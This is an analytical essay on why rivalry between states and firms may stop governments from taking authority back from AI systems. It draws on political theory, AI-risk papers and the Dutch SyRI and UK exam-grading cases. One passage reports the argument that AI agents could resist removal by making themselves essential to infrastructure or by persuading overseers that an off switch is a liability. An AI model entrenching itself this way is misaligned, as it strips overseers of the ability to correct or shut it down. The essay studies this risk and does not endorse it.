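# Competition between states and firms as an obstacle to withdrawing authority from AI

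## Giving authority to AI and taking it back

Delegated authority is the right to make decisions that others act on, given by a person or body that could have kept it. Voters give it to parliaments, parliaments to ministries, and company boards to managers. Governments and firms can also give it to AI systems and keep the legal power to take it back. Competition threatens their ability to use that power, even if the law stays the same. A state or firm may never dare to withdraw authority from its AI systems because it expects to fall too far behind rivals that don't.

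Suppose that two neighbouring states, A and B, are rivals, and that each has let AI systems run its taxes, logistics and air defence. The tax system assesses returns, chooses whom to audit and sends out demands for payment. The logistics system moves fuel, food and medical stock between ports and depots. The air defence system identifies incoming aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors without waiting for an officer. In both states, parliament gave the systems this authority by ordinary statute and can end it by a simple vote. After some years, most members of A's parliament want to do so, because citizens are getting tax demands that no official can explain and ministers no longer know why fuel is sent where it is. But B will keep using its systems, and for that reason A's parliament never holds the vote. The AI systems stay in charge against parliament's wishes, even though nobody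 has broken the law and no system has refused an order.

### What delegation is, and what revocation takes

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006), a political science work on international organisations, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, limited in time or scope, which the principal must be able to revoke. The US Congress can impeach a president, but that does not make it the president's principal, because Congress did not grant the office. Congress becomes a principal when it authorises the president to design environmental rules on its behalf and can later withdraw that authority. A's parliament meets both conditions, since it made the grant and can repeal it.

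*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It counts dividing up a job and handing out the parts as delegation only if authority and responsibility are transferred too. Much everyday use of AI is therefore not delegation, as when a tax inspector asks a model for a second opinion and then makes the decision. Courts have tried to keep the same distinction between advice and decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk of reoffending, on condition that they received warnings about its limits. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reads the ruling as allowing the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) proposes a similar limit for AI tools that summarise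 public opinion. Citizens may use them to understand one another, but governments should not treat the output as a binding decision. Such limits will be harder for offices to maintain than for courts to set, because an official can approve every recommendation unread, which hands over the decision whatever the law requires.

Revocation means taking delegated authority back, so that humans or another system decide instead. It does not undo what the agent has already done. Tomašev and colleagues use "reversibility" for whether an action can be undone, and point out that a financial trade or a deleted database has effects in the world that a draft email does not. After A's air defence system has fired an interceptor, A can still take away the system's authority to fire the next one, but it cannot recall the one already fired.

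Whether A can revoke the authority is partly a question of law, partly of engineering and partly of what A would lose, and the answers can differ. The statute lets parliament withdraw the authority, so the arrangement has legal revocability. The engineering question is whether the systems will stop on command. Rost, who writes about a possible future AI far more capable than the people it governs, argues that designers must guarantee shutdown technically, because a constitutional clause does not stop a machine. AI safety researchers study this problem under the name of corrigibility. Even if A's engineers have solved it and can turn everything off in an afternoon, A has affordable revocability only if it could withdraw the authority without losses so grave that it would never choose to.

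Competition mainly increases what A loses by withdrawing authority from AI. B cannot stop A from passing a law or switching its systems off, but by continuing to use AI, B can make either step more damaging to A. A would lose whatever speed or accuracy the systems had brought even if it had no competitors. The rest of the loss comes from falling behind B, and several mechanisms can increase it. The loss may also differ between services, so that A could bear to take back control of its taxes but not its air defence. *Measuring Delegation* (Brown, 2009) makes the general point that delegation is never permanent and varies only in how much is lost by retracting it.

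These definitions raise a difficulty. If a grant of authority must be revocable to count as delegation, a grant that would always be too damaging to withdraw looks like delegation in name only. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act through a person's online accounts, argues that the arrangement starts to resemble a transfer of the account if the user cannot end the agent's access. Applying this to an agent that the user could dismiss, but only with serious harm to themselves, is a further step, and a critic could reject it. A right that is harmful to exercise is still a right, and the harm may lessen. An employee who cannot afford to resign has not become the employer's property. Even so, the critic would have to concede that such a right does not serve the purpose people wanted it for.

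### Why the power to take authority back matters

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) treats government as a trust. Locke argues that the people should judge whether a ruler or legislature has betrayed that trust, since anyone who appoints a deputy must "have still a power to discard him". But once a people has given lawmaking power to an assembly with no end date, it cannot take that power back on a whim. The power returns to the people when a fixed term ends or when those in office forfeit it by misconduct. Locke gives legislatures more freedom over those who only carry out the laws, whose powers a legislature may take back whenever it finds cause. He also says a legislature may not transfer lawmaking itself to anyone else. A's AI systems carry out statutes that parliament still writes, so by Locke's standards parliament may take back their authority without first proving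 a betrayal, but it could not have let them set the tax rates.

Locke also saw that a right of this kind can come too late. He wrote that it is "rather mockery than relief" to tell people they may set up a new legislature after oppression or a foreign power has destroyed the old one, and he concluded that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. The passage concerns force and fraud, and nobody in A has used either. Still, his complaint fits a parliament that may repeal a statute at any time but would always lose too much by doing so.

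The same book can be used to defend the right to withdraw authority from the systems, but it also supplies an argument for leaving them alone. Locke held that foreign conquest is the usual way for a whole society to dissolve, and that a ruler who delivers the people into the power of another state destroys the government. A parliament that switched off its air defence and lost the country to B would have betrayed its trust more thoroughly than one that left a machine in charge.

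Another reply is that revocability hardly matters if AI systems decide better than people do. The standard answer comes from *Democratic Authority* (2007), in which the political philosopher David Estlund was writing about human experts. He defines authority as the moral power to require things of others by command, and argues that knowing best does not give anyone that power. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, where most of us defer to experts, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In politics, Estlund argues, a claim to rule must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, which includes many mistaken ones and excludes only views such as those of the vicious or the crazy. Claims to superior wisdom rarely meet this standard, because reasonable people disagree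 about who is wise.

Estlund defended the argument in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006) against the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought experts should have more say because voters are so biased about economics. Estlund replied that the reasoning would be no better or worse with "Catholics" in place of "economists". When Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people too, Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said that some bosses are legitimate. He claimed only that knowing best does not make them so. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" sounds much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

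Estlund's book gives a partial answer in which competence has a role. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. Nobody would owe a coin toss the same respect. On this account, competence helps to justify a procedure that people can generally accept, but it does not entitle the competent to rule without one. Applied to A, this means that the tax system's accuracy is a good reason for parliament to use it, but its authority to demand money comes from the statute.

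People in A first obeyed the system because their parliament had chosen the arrangement. If repealing the statute would now mean losing to B, they obey to avoid that loss. Rost argues that an override on paper is insufficient when the people who hold it lack the practical capacity to use it. In the case Rost considers, they lack that capacity because the AI outclasses them. Rivalry could also leave them unable to use the override, even if the system is quite ordinary software.

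The arrangement is not necessarily illegitimate. A also cannot safely disband its army while B keeps one, and few people think this makes armies illegitimate. The comparison is imperfect, because A's parliament still decides what its army does but has handed many decisions of that kind to the AI systems. Still, a reasonable citizen could accept necessity as a reason, and the case for revocability is weaker where the danger from B is real than where ministers merely assert it.

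### Replacing a system, leaving AI and pausing development

Locke observed that a people may change the persons in its legislature, the form of the legislature, or both. AI allows a similar choice. If A is unhappy with the firm that supplies its tax system, it can hire another. Several suppliers may compete for the contract, which tends to make switching cheap. The new system works at roughly the same speed as the old one, so A does not fall behind B, and no human assesses a tax return at any point. Switching may be harder if the current supplier holds the records in a format nobody else can read, and it may help less if every product on the market rests on the same underlying model and shares its faults.

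Returning the whole field of taxation to humans is a much larger undertaking, because it requires fallback capacity, meaning the trained people, records and simpler systems needed to carry on without the AI. B's conduct also matters here, unlike when A changes suppliers, because A gives up AI in that field while B keeps it. Firms face the same two choices. A bank that changes the vendor of its automated lending system may hardly notice the difference, but a bank that goes back to loan officers has to compete with rivals that still approve loans in seconds. Competition between suppliers can thus make it easy to take authority away from a particular AI, while competition between users makes it hard to return that authority to people. A government that says it can always change its supplier has not shown that it can return decisions to people, which may be what its citizens were asking about.

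A pause in the development of new AI models is also different from withdrawing authority, because it stops the training of future systems but leaves those already in service in place. A could halt all training tomorrow and its tax system would still send out demands. It could also give taxation back to inspectors while its laboratories trained larger models than ever. A pause gives up a capability that the state does not yet have, while withdrawal gives up one on which ministries, companies and perhaps an air force already depend. The experience of pauses is therefore at best indirect evidence about withdrawal.

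### Two kinds of trap

Suppose, finally, that A and B would each prefer to have humans back in charge if the other did the same. If both still keep their AI systems, they have a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and both end up with a result they like less than one they could reach together. Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem that look the same to an outside observer.

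Suppose the owners of two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If one closes, the other can get all the Sunday trade by opening, and if one opens, the other loses customers unless it opens too. Each owner therefore opens whatever the other does, so they share the same trade they would have shared anyway and neither has a day off. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

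In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, no one gains by shirking if everyone else cooperates. The textbook *Making Good Choices* illustrates this with group work that succeeds only if everybody contributes. A student who expects the others to do their share wants to do hers, because the project will succeed with her and fail without her. But if she suspects that someone else has already left, she will leave too rather than waste her weekend, so the group can fail even though every member wanted to take part.

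If states A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, A will keep its AI systems even when it is certain that B is about to withdraw, because being the only one with them is an advantage. A promise from B won't change A's decision, so something else, such as a penalty, has to change what A gains by holding out. In an assurance game, A would prefer to withdraw if B did, and needs only good grounds for believing that B will. Which game they are in depends on how much either state would gain by being the only one to keep its systems. That gain may be small in taxation and very large in air defence.

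## The view that no state can afford to withdraw alone

Several writers on AI risk think this gain would be large in most important fields, including commerce and ordinary government as well as defence. If they are right, many states will end up in the position of A's parliament. They argue that firms and states come to depend on AI through many separate decisions, and that competition from rivals makes those decisions hard to reverse.

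### How dependence builds up

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state the argument most compactly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. Most of their paper is about national security, but one passage explains how people could lose control of AI without any system disobeying an order.

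The process starts with firms. A company that refuses to let AI guide its decisions falls behind competitors that do, until it has to do the same. Human checks don't solve the problem, because commerce comes to move faster than people can follow. A bank whose loan officers review every automated decision will approve loans about as slowly as a bank with no automated system. Replacing managers with AI then starts to look inevitable, although nobody in the firm set out to give up authority.

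*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, gives further reasons to expect this pressure. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computers that run it. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet minimum wages and safety standards, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. A's parliament could remove this legal advantage by taxing or regulating automated work, but only for firms under its jurisdiction.

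According to Hendrycks and colleagues, once AI runs enough of the economy, firms need still more of it to keep pace. Firms start by using it for emails and administration, and later hand over whole projects, departments and supply chains. The pressure at this stage can come from customers and suppliers as well as competitors. A's tax office has no competitor, but if companies use AI to prepare returns that exploit thousands of small gaps in the tax code, its human inspectors will fall behind, regardless of what B does.

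Entanglement comes next. Infrastructure and markets come to rely on AI so heavily that removing it risks collapse, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. The loss of skills may begin before AI does the work because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human abilities once they expect a task to be automated. A student who thinks that AI will soon assess all taxes will not train as a tax inspector, so A's ability to fall back on humans could shrink while humans still run the tax office.

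The grid comparison shows less than it seems to, because engineers and regulators still decide how the grid runs even though a country cannot do without electricity. Dependence on a technology becomes a loss of authority only when the technology also makes the decisions. This stage of the argument also does not depend on competition, since a country with no rivals could let its inspectors' skills decay and then find that it could not do without the software.

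In the armed forces, by contrast, nearly all the difficulty comes from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could not take AI out of its military without endangering the country, because a modern force without AI would be no match for one that had it. Most of the harm here is relative loss, which is what a party loses by falling behind a rival, apart from the direct benefits it gives up. Delay matters more here than in tax collection, because an officer who takes a minute to authorise an interceptor may miss the missile, while a tax inspector who takes a week over a return still collects the tax.

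The account is plausible because no stage requires anyone to act foolishly. Each decision saves time or money, and only their combined effect is alarming. The authors themselves call AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential, and they list human control over such command systems among the problems with no fixed solution. A state that followed their advice would take some of the steps they warn about. They would presumably answer that staying out is worse, but every state caught in the competition would think the same.

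The passage gives no measurements for its claims. It states that firms that refuse AI decisions will fall behind, but not by how much, in which industries or how soon.

### Elections that decide less

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to states. A country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a disadvantage against countries willing to give AI more power, and the advantages of moving first push governments to adopt it early. They also describe two attractions unrelated to foreign rivals. AI could make administration cheaper and more consistent, and it could replace officials who take bribes or build their own power bases. A government that adopted AI for those reasons would have little wish to give it up even if every other country did.

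In the milder future they describe, people still vote and politicians still pass laws, but these procedures matter less. Politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, but they may need more AI to review the systems' decisions. Before a vote on revocation, A's ministers would want an estimate of what the state would lose by withdrawing, and they would probably have to get it from the systems they were thinking of removing.

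Citizens may also lose influence over the government. States have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done at least as much as elections to keep governments responsive. They point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing would be in a similar position. The comparison is loose, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and still is one.

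A public could lose influence over its government even if withdrawal were safe, and withdrawal could be too dangerous even if the public kept full control. In the first case, withdrawal might carry little risk, but ministers would no longer care what the public wanted. An agreement with B would reduce the danger of withdrawing but would do little about ministers who had stopped listening.

### Selection without a decision

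*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), published two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*, makes a more general argument about competition. It includes a story, labeled speculative, about people who at first check AI output carefully. After months or years without having to correct anything, they drop the checks to save effort. They then give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to more willing competitors, which gain influence.

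The theory behind the story comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks applies them mainly to AI agents, which differ in design, resemble the versions they were built from, and get copied at different rates.

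The same reasoning can apply to the organisations that use AI, which is why a firm's determination to keep humans in charge may not be enough. Suppose that banks with loan officers and banks with automated lending each start with half the market. If the banks with loan officers grow by 2 per cent a year and the automated ones by 7 per cent, after twenty years the banks with loan officers have only 28 per cent of the market, even if none of them has changed its policy. Whether this selection effect is large enough to worry about depends on the gap in growth. If the gap is half a percentage point, the banks with loan officers still have about 48 per cent after twenty years.

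Selection is slower among states than among firms, because states rarely go out of business. A country that grows more slowly than its neighbours usually survives and may be content. The pressure on it comes from fear of attack, loss of influence and imitation of whoever seems to be winning. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 work by MacInnes and others, which argues that such pressure shapes how states treat their people, because under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." How far this holds for AI depends on how much security and wealth a state gives up by keeping human officials.

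Hendrycks also expects the AI agents themselves to resist removal. Agents that make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems, or persuade their overseers that an off switch is a liability, would last longer than others. Competition between A and B might encourage this resistance, but the resistance is a separate obstacle from what a state would lose by withdrawing.

### Lawful policies and automatic punishment

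Rivalry over AI is a new case of an older problem in political theory. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that democracies with market economies do not dare to pass many reforms that they are free to pass. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the point with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight or imposes the strictest possible environmental rules on industry. Either policy might be lawful, but businesses would hire fewer people, invest less or move abroad, hurting the voters the policy was meant to help.

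Nobody has to organise, threaten or even intend this punishment. A government cannot order people to invest, so it has to induce them, and investment falls when the inducement weakens. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom stressed in later work that governments depend on the private sector for their public standing and fall when unemployment is high. Ministers who expect to lose office over such reforms have good reason to avoid them.

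France experienced this in the early 1980s, when President François Mitterrand's Socialist government raised spending and redistributed income while the other major economies were still in recession. Inflation rose, the balance of payments worsened, and pressure on the currency markets forced the government to devalue the franc several times. It then reversed many of its policies and turned to austerity. The government was legally free to continue, but it struggled partly because it had acted alone.

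A parliament that took lending decisions back from AI could meet the same reaction if investors expected its banks to fall behind and moved their money to B. It would still have the legal power to withdraw the AI's authority but could no longer afford to use it. Lindblom's account does leave some room for choice. In Farrelly's summary, the market represses change without completely stopping it, and Farrelly himself concludes that a just society should go ahead with a reform when its likely benefits exceed the likely punishment. According to Social Science Works, Lindblom held in his later work that business leaders make many far-reaching decisions that the market hardly forces on them. If so, some firms could keep people in charge and survive, and a manager who says that competition left no choice may be mistaken.

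In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to test the wider theory behind Lindblom's argument, that every government under capitalism must protect the interests of the people who own productive wealth. They found that the theory is false once policies are in place, because a government with the right taxes and transfers can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way it likes while private investment continues.

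Suppose an owner can take 100 euros of profit out of a company today, or reinvest it and take out 110 next year. A steady 40 per cent tax on profits taken out leaves the owner with 60 euros today or 66 next year. Waiting still yields 10 per cent, so the owner has the same reason to invest as without the tax. But if there is no tax today and the owner expects the 40 per cent tax to start next year, the choice is between 100 euros now and 66 later, and the owner takes the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein likewise found in their model that a policy that does not harm investment once it is in force can reduce investment while people are waiting for it.

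Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, concluded that free movement of capital across borders tightens the constraint only if investors expect taxes to rise. As long as taxes are stable, a government can tax uninvested profits heavily without affecting private investment, whether or not capital can leave. Business also often loses political battles, which is another reason to doubt the constraint. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that scholars who stressed the state's dependence on capital struggled to explain these losses.

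These results weaken Lindblom's conclusion more than they weaken the argument about AI. A tax on profits can redistribute money without changing production, but withdrawing AI changes how the work is done and may reduce output. No tax or transfer will make a human loan officer as fast as the software. The models also deal with investors and do not cover the threat from a hostile neighbour.

The finding about waiting applies better here, and it is bad news for A. Parliament would have to train inspectors and rebuild records before it could withdraw the tax system from AI. It would therefore have to announce the change years ahead, and investors could react throughout that time. Investment might recover once the new arrangement had settled, but the government would probably face an election before then.

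### What people inside AI companies report

AI companies face a related pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

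The statement is about developing new systems, not withdrawing ones already in use. It is good evidence that many people who know the industry believe companies cannot easily slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But this belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and the statement includes no estimate of what it would lose by stopping.

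Withdrawing authority from AI could in one respect be easier than slowing its development. If a laboratory's latest model helps to design the next one, even a short delay may put the laboratory further and further behind its competitors. A tax office that withdraws authority from AI does not face this growing disadvantage, although it would be giving up a system it already uses.

### From rivalry to coordinated institutions

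If one state cannot withdraw because another would keep its AI systems, the obvious remedy is joint withdrawal, in which each acts on condition that the other does the same. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least power. They conclude that limits on AI depend on international coordination and that, even with it, the limits will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit requires people to give up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Hendrycks likewise says that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, though he calls the coordination required unprecedented.

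Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but have little faith in voluntary restraint, at least in AI development. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would stop, and because without a way to check what others are doing, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose instead that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's project that aims at dominance through AI. Such threats might stop B from building a decisive weapon, but they would not help A's parliament take back its tax system from AI.

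Competition between states is therefore not enough to establish the case for coordinated institutions. Part of that case depends on whether a power still counts as a power when using it would be too damaging, which is a question of definition that no data can settle. The rest depends on factual claims that these works assert or assume but do not measure.

One assumption behind this view is that organisations fall far behind when they return decisions to people. Studies of firms and industries could show how large the gap is, as could experience in war for armies. The gap may well differ from one field to another. If so, the view would be true of some kinds of authority and false of others.

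Some of the loss from withdrawing does not depend on rivals, although the view attributes the loss mainly to them. If A has no trained inspectors left, its tax office will fail when it closes its AI system, even if B closes its own on the same day. A treaty can reduce A's loss relative to B, but it cannot restore skills or records. Where entanglement is the main obstacle, A needs to rebuild its fallback capacity, and it can do much of that without B's consent.

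The argument also works only if national law cannot solve enough of the problem. A single bank may be unable to give up automated lending alone, but the national parliament can require every bank in the country to do so at once, so that no domestic competitor gains. The problem remains only where foreign banks can take the business or the rival is another state. Researchers can measure how much of an economy is exposed in this way.

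Finally, states would have to be able to make and keep an agreement, which depends partly on what they can observe. Millions of taxpayers would notice if B went back to human inspectors, but an air defence battery looks much the same from outside whether or not an officer has to approve each shot.

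## The view that national law and capacity come first

Other writers argue that A's parliament should first write better laws, keep its tax inspectors trained and practise switching off its AI systems. They think it should negotiate with B only in fields where A's options really depend on what B does.

Some writers on AI defend parts of this view. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept rules for AI when bodies they already recognise, such as legislatures and agencies, write and revise them, and that no single global design can win this acceptance everywhere. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose checks and balances between people, states, companies and AI systems, and rely on liberal democratic institutions to supply them. Both works focus mainly on who may rightfully hold power within a society, and less on what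 a country loses by falling behind another. The rest of the case comes from general political theory, trade economics and the record of governments that have taken decisions back from automated systems.

### Public authority without a foreign rival

Governments make many decisions in which they face no foreign competition. If one country takes a week longer to grade an exam or check a housing benefit claim, other countries gain almost nothing. Two cases from 2020, one Dutch and one British, show that authority can be withdrawn from AI when no rival stands to profit.

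The Dutch system, SyRI, linked records from different public bodies on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. It scored people against secret risk indicators, and after analysts had checked the results, the ministry could report someone as worth investigating for fraud. A report did not by itself stop anyone's benefits. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation later joined them. In February 2020 the Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check the indicators or the model. The court ordered the state to pay about 3,250 euros in costs.

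The government did not appeal the SyRI ruling. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment (2020), in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, told parliament that no SyRI project was running, that no new requests had come in for some time, and that the tool had not proved effective against fraud. The court knew of only five projects since the law took effect. The state therefore lost little by giving SyRI up.

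Even so, the withdrawal was incomplete. *The Algorithm Addiction*, a Lighthouse Reports investigation based partly on freedom of information requests, found that agencies were still profiling residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. Legal experts and the original claimants considered the method a slightly adapted SyRI. In November 2023, more than three and a half years after the ruling, the government announced that it would halt all such neighbourhood projects, according to a later Lighthouse Reports article (2024).

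Other kinds of profiling continued, and in May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for an end to the government's current uses of it. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the inquiry, explains that profiling had spread because agencies hoped to catch many offenders with few staff, politicians wanted action on fraud, and officials had too much faith in technology. These pressures were domestic, and a treaty with another country would not have removed them.

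The British withdrawal took days. After the pandemic closed schools in 2020, exam regulators in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used statistical models to calculate grades from past results and teachers' estimates and rankings. England published its A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. According to Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* (2020), the model had lowered more than 250,000 of the teachers' grades. Four days later, the government and the regulator, Ofqual, abandoned the model. Students got the grade their teachers had submitted, or the calculated grade if that was higher, according to the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020).

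Ministers could act this fast because schools had already submitted teachers' grades for use in the model, so the regulator had a complete set to fall back on. Universities bore much of the burden. The UK government lifted the caps on places in medicine, dentistry, veterinary science and teacher training, promised extra teaching grants, and told students that some might have to defer (*Action agreed to support students into preferred universities*, 2020). Grading in England returned to its pre-pandemic standard only in 2023, according to the UK government's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, summer 2023* (2023), though the cancellation of exams in 2021 contributed to the delay.

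The reversal also affected later decisions. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a backlash. It quoted the education secretary's promise to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" in 2021.

Neighbouring governments influenced one another in the opposite direction from A and B. Scotland gave up its calculated grades first, on 11 August. The Welsh education minister, Kirsty Williams, followed six days later, citing "decisions elsewhere" while still defending the strengths of the Welsh system, as Research Professional News reported in *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Students from all four nations apply to many of the same universities, so a government that kept its model risked leaving its own students with lower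 grades than their competitors.

Supporters of international coordination can accept all of this and still doubt that it proves much. SyRI had not proved useful and the public had lost trust in the exam model within days, so neither government gave up a system that worked. Neither system had been in use long enough for people to lose the skills to replace it. A's parliament faces a harder choice if its tax system is accurate, its inspectors have retired and its businesses can move to B. The two cases do show that the size of the international problem depends on how much public authority resembles air defence rather than exam grading. If most of the decisions that citizens care about resemble exam grading, most of the work is domestic, even if the remaining cases are far more dangerous.

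### Binding a later parliament

Another argument for starting with national law and capacity comes from political theory. In the Greek story, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being able to steer towards them. Many writers have described constitutions as similar precommitments, which a people makes while thinking clearly to protect itself from unwise decisions later.

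Country A's parliament could write into the constitution that no AI system may hold public authority that parliament cannot withdraw, and require a two-thirds majority to change the rule. Suppose that ten years later a supplier offers a faster AI tax system on condition that A closes its training college for tax inspectors. Ministers facing an election might like the savings, but the clause would give opponents grounds to stop them. If they succeeded, the next majority could still choose to withdraw the system's authority, because A would still be training inspectors.

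The social theorist Jon Elster did much to popularise this idea but later came to doubt it. In *Ulises revisitado*, he recalls offering independent central banks and regular elections as examples of a society binding itself, and says he took the idea more seriously than it deserved. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to a later book, he credits his change of mind largely to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that political actors never want to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks Seip overstated the point but was closer to the truth than those who see a constitution as mainly an act of self-restraint.

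Elster gives two examples of constitution-makers binding others rather than themselves. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the French assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 then barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The second example is hypothetical. A majority of 51 per cent supports property rights but expects to become a minority, so it binds its opponents by writing those rights into the constitution and requiring 67 per cent to remove them.

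Elster still accepts part of the idea. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 deliberately created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws. He also points out that a rule can have good effects whatever its authors intended. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and another to adopt it, which leaves time for a passing mood to fade.

Seip's objection has less force against a clause that keeps a choice open than against one that settles a policy. If AI authority lapses every five years unless parliament renews it, a later majority that likes the systems can keep them. The clause mainly restricts ministers and suppliers who want to make the arrangement permanent. It would still obstruct a majority with good reasons for a longer commitment, perhaps because no supplier will build an air defence system on a five-year contract.

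Elster's analysis also supports the best reply from the coordination side. A person who inherits money can put it in a bank that will not release it for a year, but he argues that a society has no outside body to enforce its commitments except international institutions with the power to do so, such as the International Monetary Fund. Parliaments can amend constitutions, as India's regularly did after its supreme court struck down laws. If A wants a firm commitment, a treaty may therefore bind it more firmly than a constitutional clause.

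The comparison is also difficult because Ulysses would soon have sailed past the Sirens, while B will still be there next year. A majority that keeps AI in charge of air defence because B does so may be judging its situation correctly, and a constitution that forced it to withdraw that authority could put the country in danger. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who warned after helping to draft the French constitution of 1848 that a nation bound too tightly may become enraged by its bonds. A clause on AI is easier to defend if it protects the ability to withdraw authority and leaves the decision to whoever is in office.

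### Keeping a promise to stop

Even if rivals have to withdraw together, each must carry out the withdrawal itself. Suppose A and B sign a treaty to return air defence decisions to officers. A's parliament must ratify it, and A's army must train the officers, change the software and write new orders. No international body has the staff to do this for them. If A cannot stop its own systems, it cannot keep its promise, and once B realises this, B has no reason to keep its own.

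This argument rests on how treaties ordinarily work and would apply equally to fishing quotas. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add a reason for urgency specific to AI, arguing that regulation often arrives only after design choices have had effects throughout a system, and that later legal controls struggle to undo those effects. A state that waits for a treaty before considering shutdown may find that none of its suppliers' systems can be shut down safely.

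The SyRI case illustrates the dependence on national institutions. The claimants won under the European Convention on Human Rights, but Dutch judges applied the treaty and a Dutch ministry had to comply. When agencies continued similar profiling, journalists exposed it. If the Netherlands had promised another government to give up such systems, both that government and Dutch ministers might have believed for years that the promise was being kept.

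The same case also supports the opposing view. Dutch lawmakers had considered the right to private life when they wrote the SyRI law and thought their safeguards sufficient. National institutions carried out the withdrawal, but they needed a right guaranteed by treaty to overturn the lawmakers' decision.

Supporters of coordination can also object to doing all the national work first. A finance minister is unlikely to pay for spare officers and simpler radar software if everyone believes that withdrawal is impossible while B keeps its systems. The prospect of an agreement may make the spending worthwhile, and a treaty could require each side to build up its capacity before either withdraws anything. This is a good objection, but it does not weaken the claim that the treaty will fail if nobody does the national work.

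### Limiting exposure to competition

A state can also reduce what it loses to foreign rivals by limiting how far they can compete in its markets. The economist Dani Rodrik developed the theory behind this option for trade and finance, not AI. Under Rodrik's trilemma, a country can combine any two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics, but it cannot fully have all three.

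Rodrik uses "deep integration" to mean a world in which national borders hardly hinder trade and finance. A sovereign state in such a world has to keep the policies that investors and traders want, so elections change little. People who want both deep integration and democracy have to move much of their politics to global institutions that answer to voters across borders. Rodrik favours the remaining option, which is to keep sovereignty and democracy and accept less integration. His model is the system set up at Bretton Woods in 1944, under which countries opened much of their trade but could restrict flows of capital.

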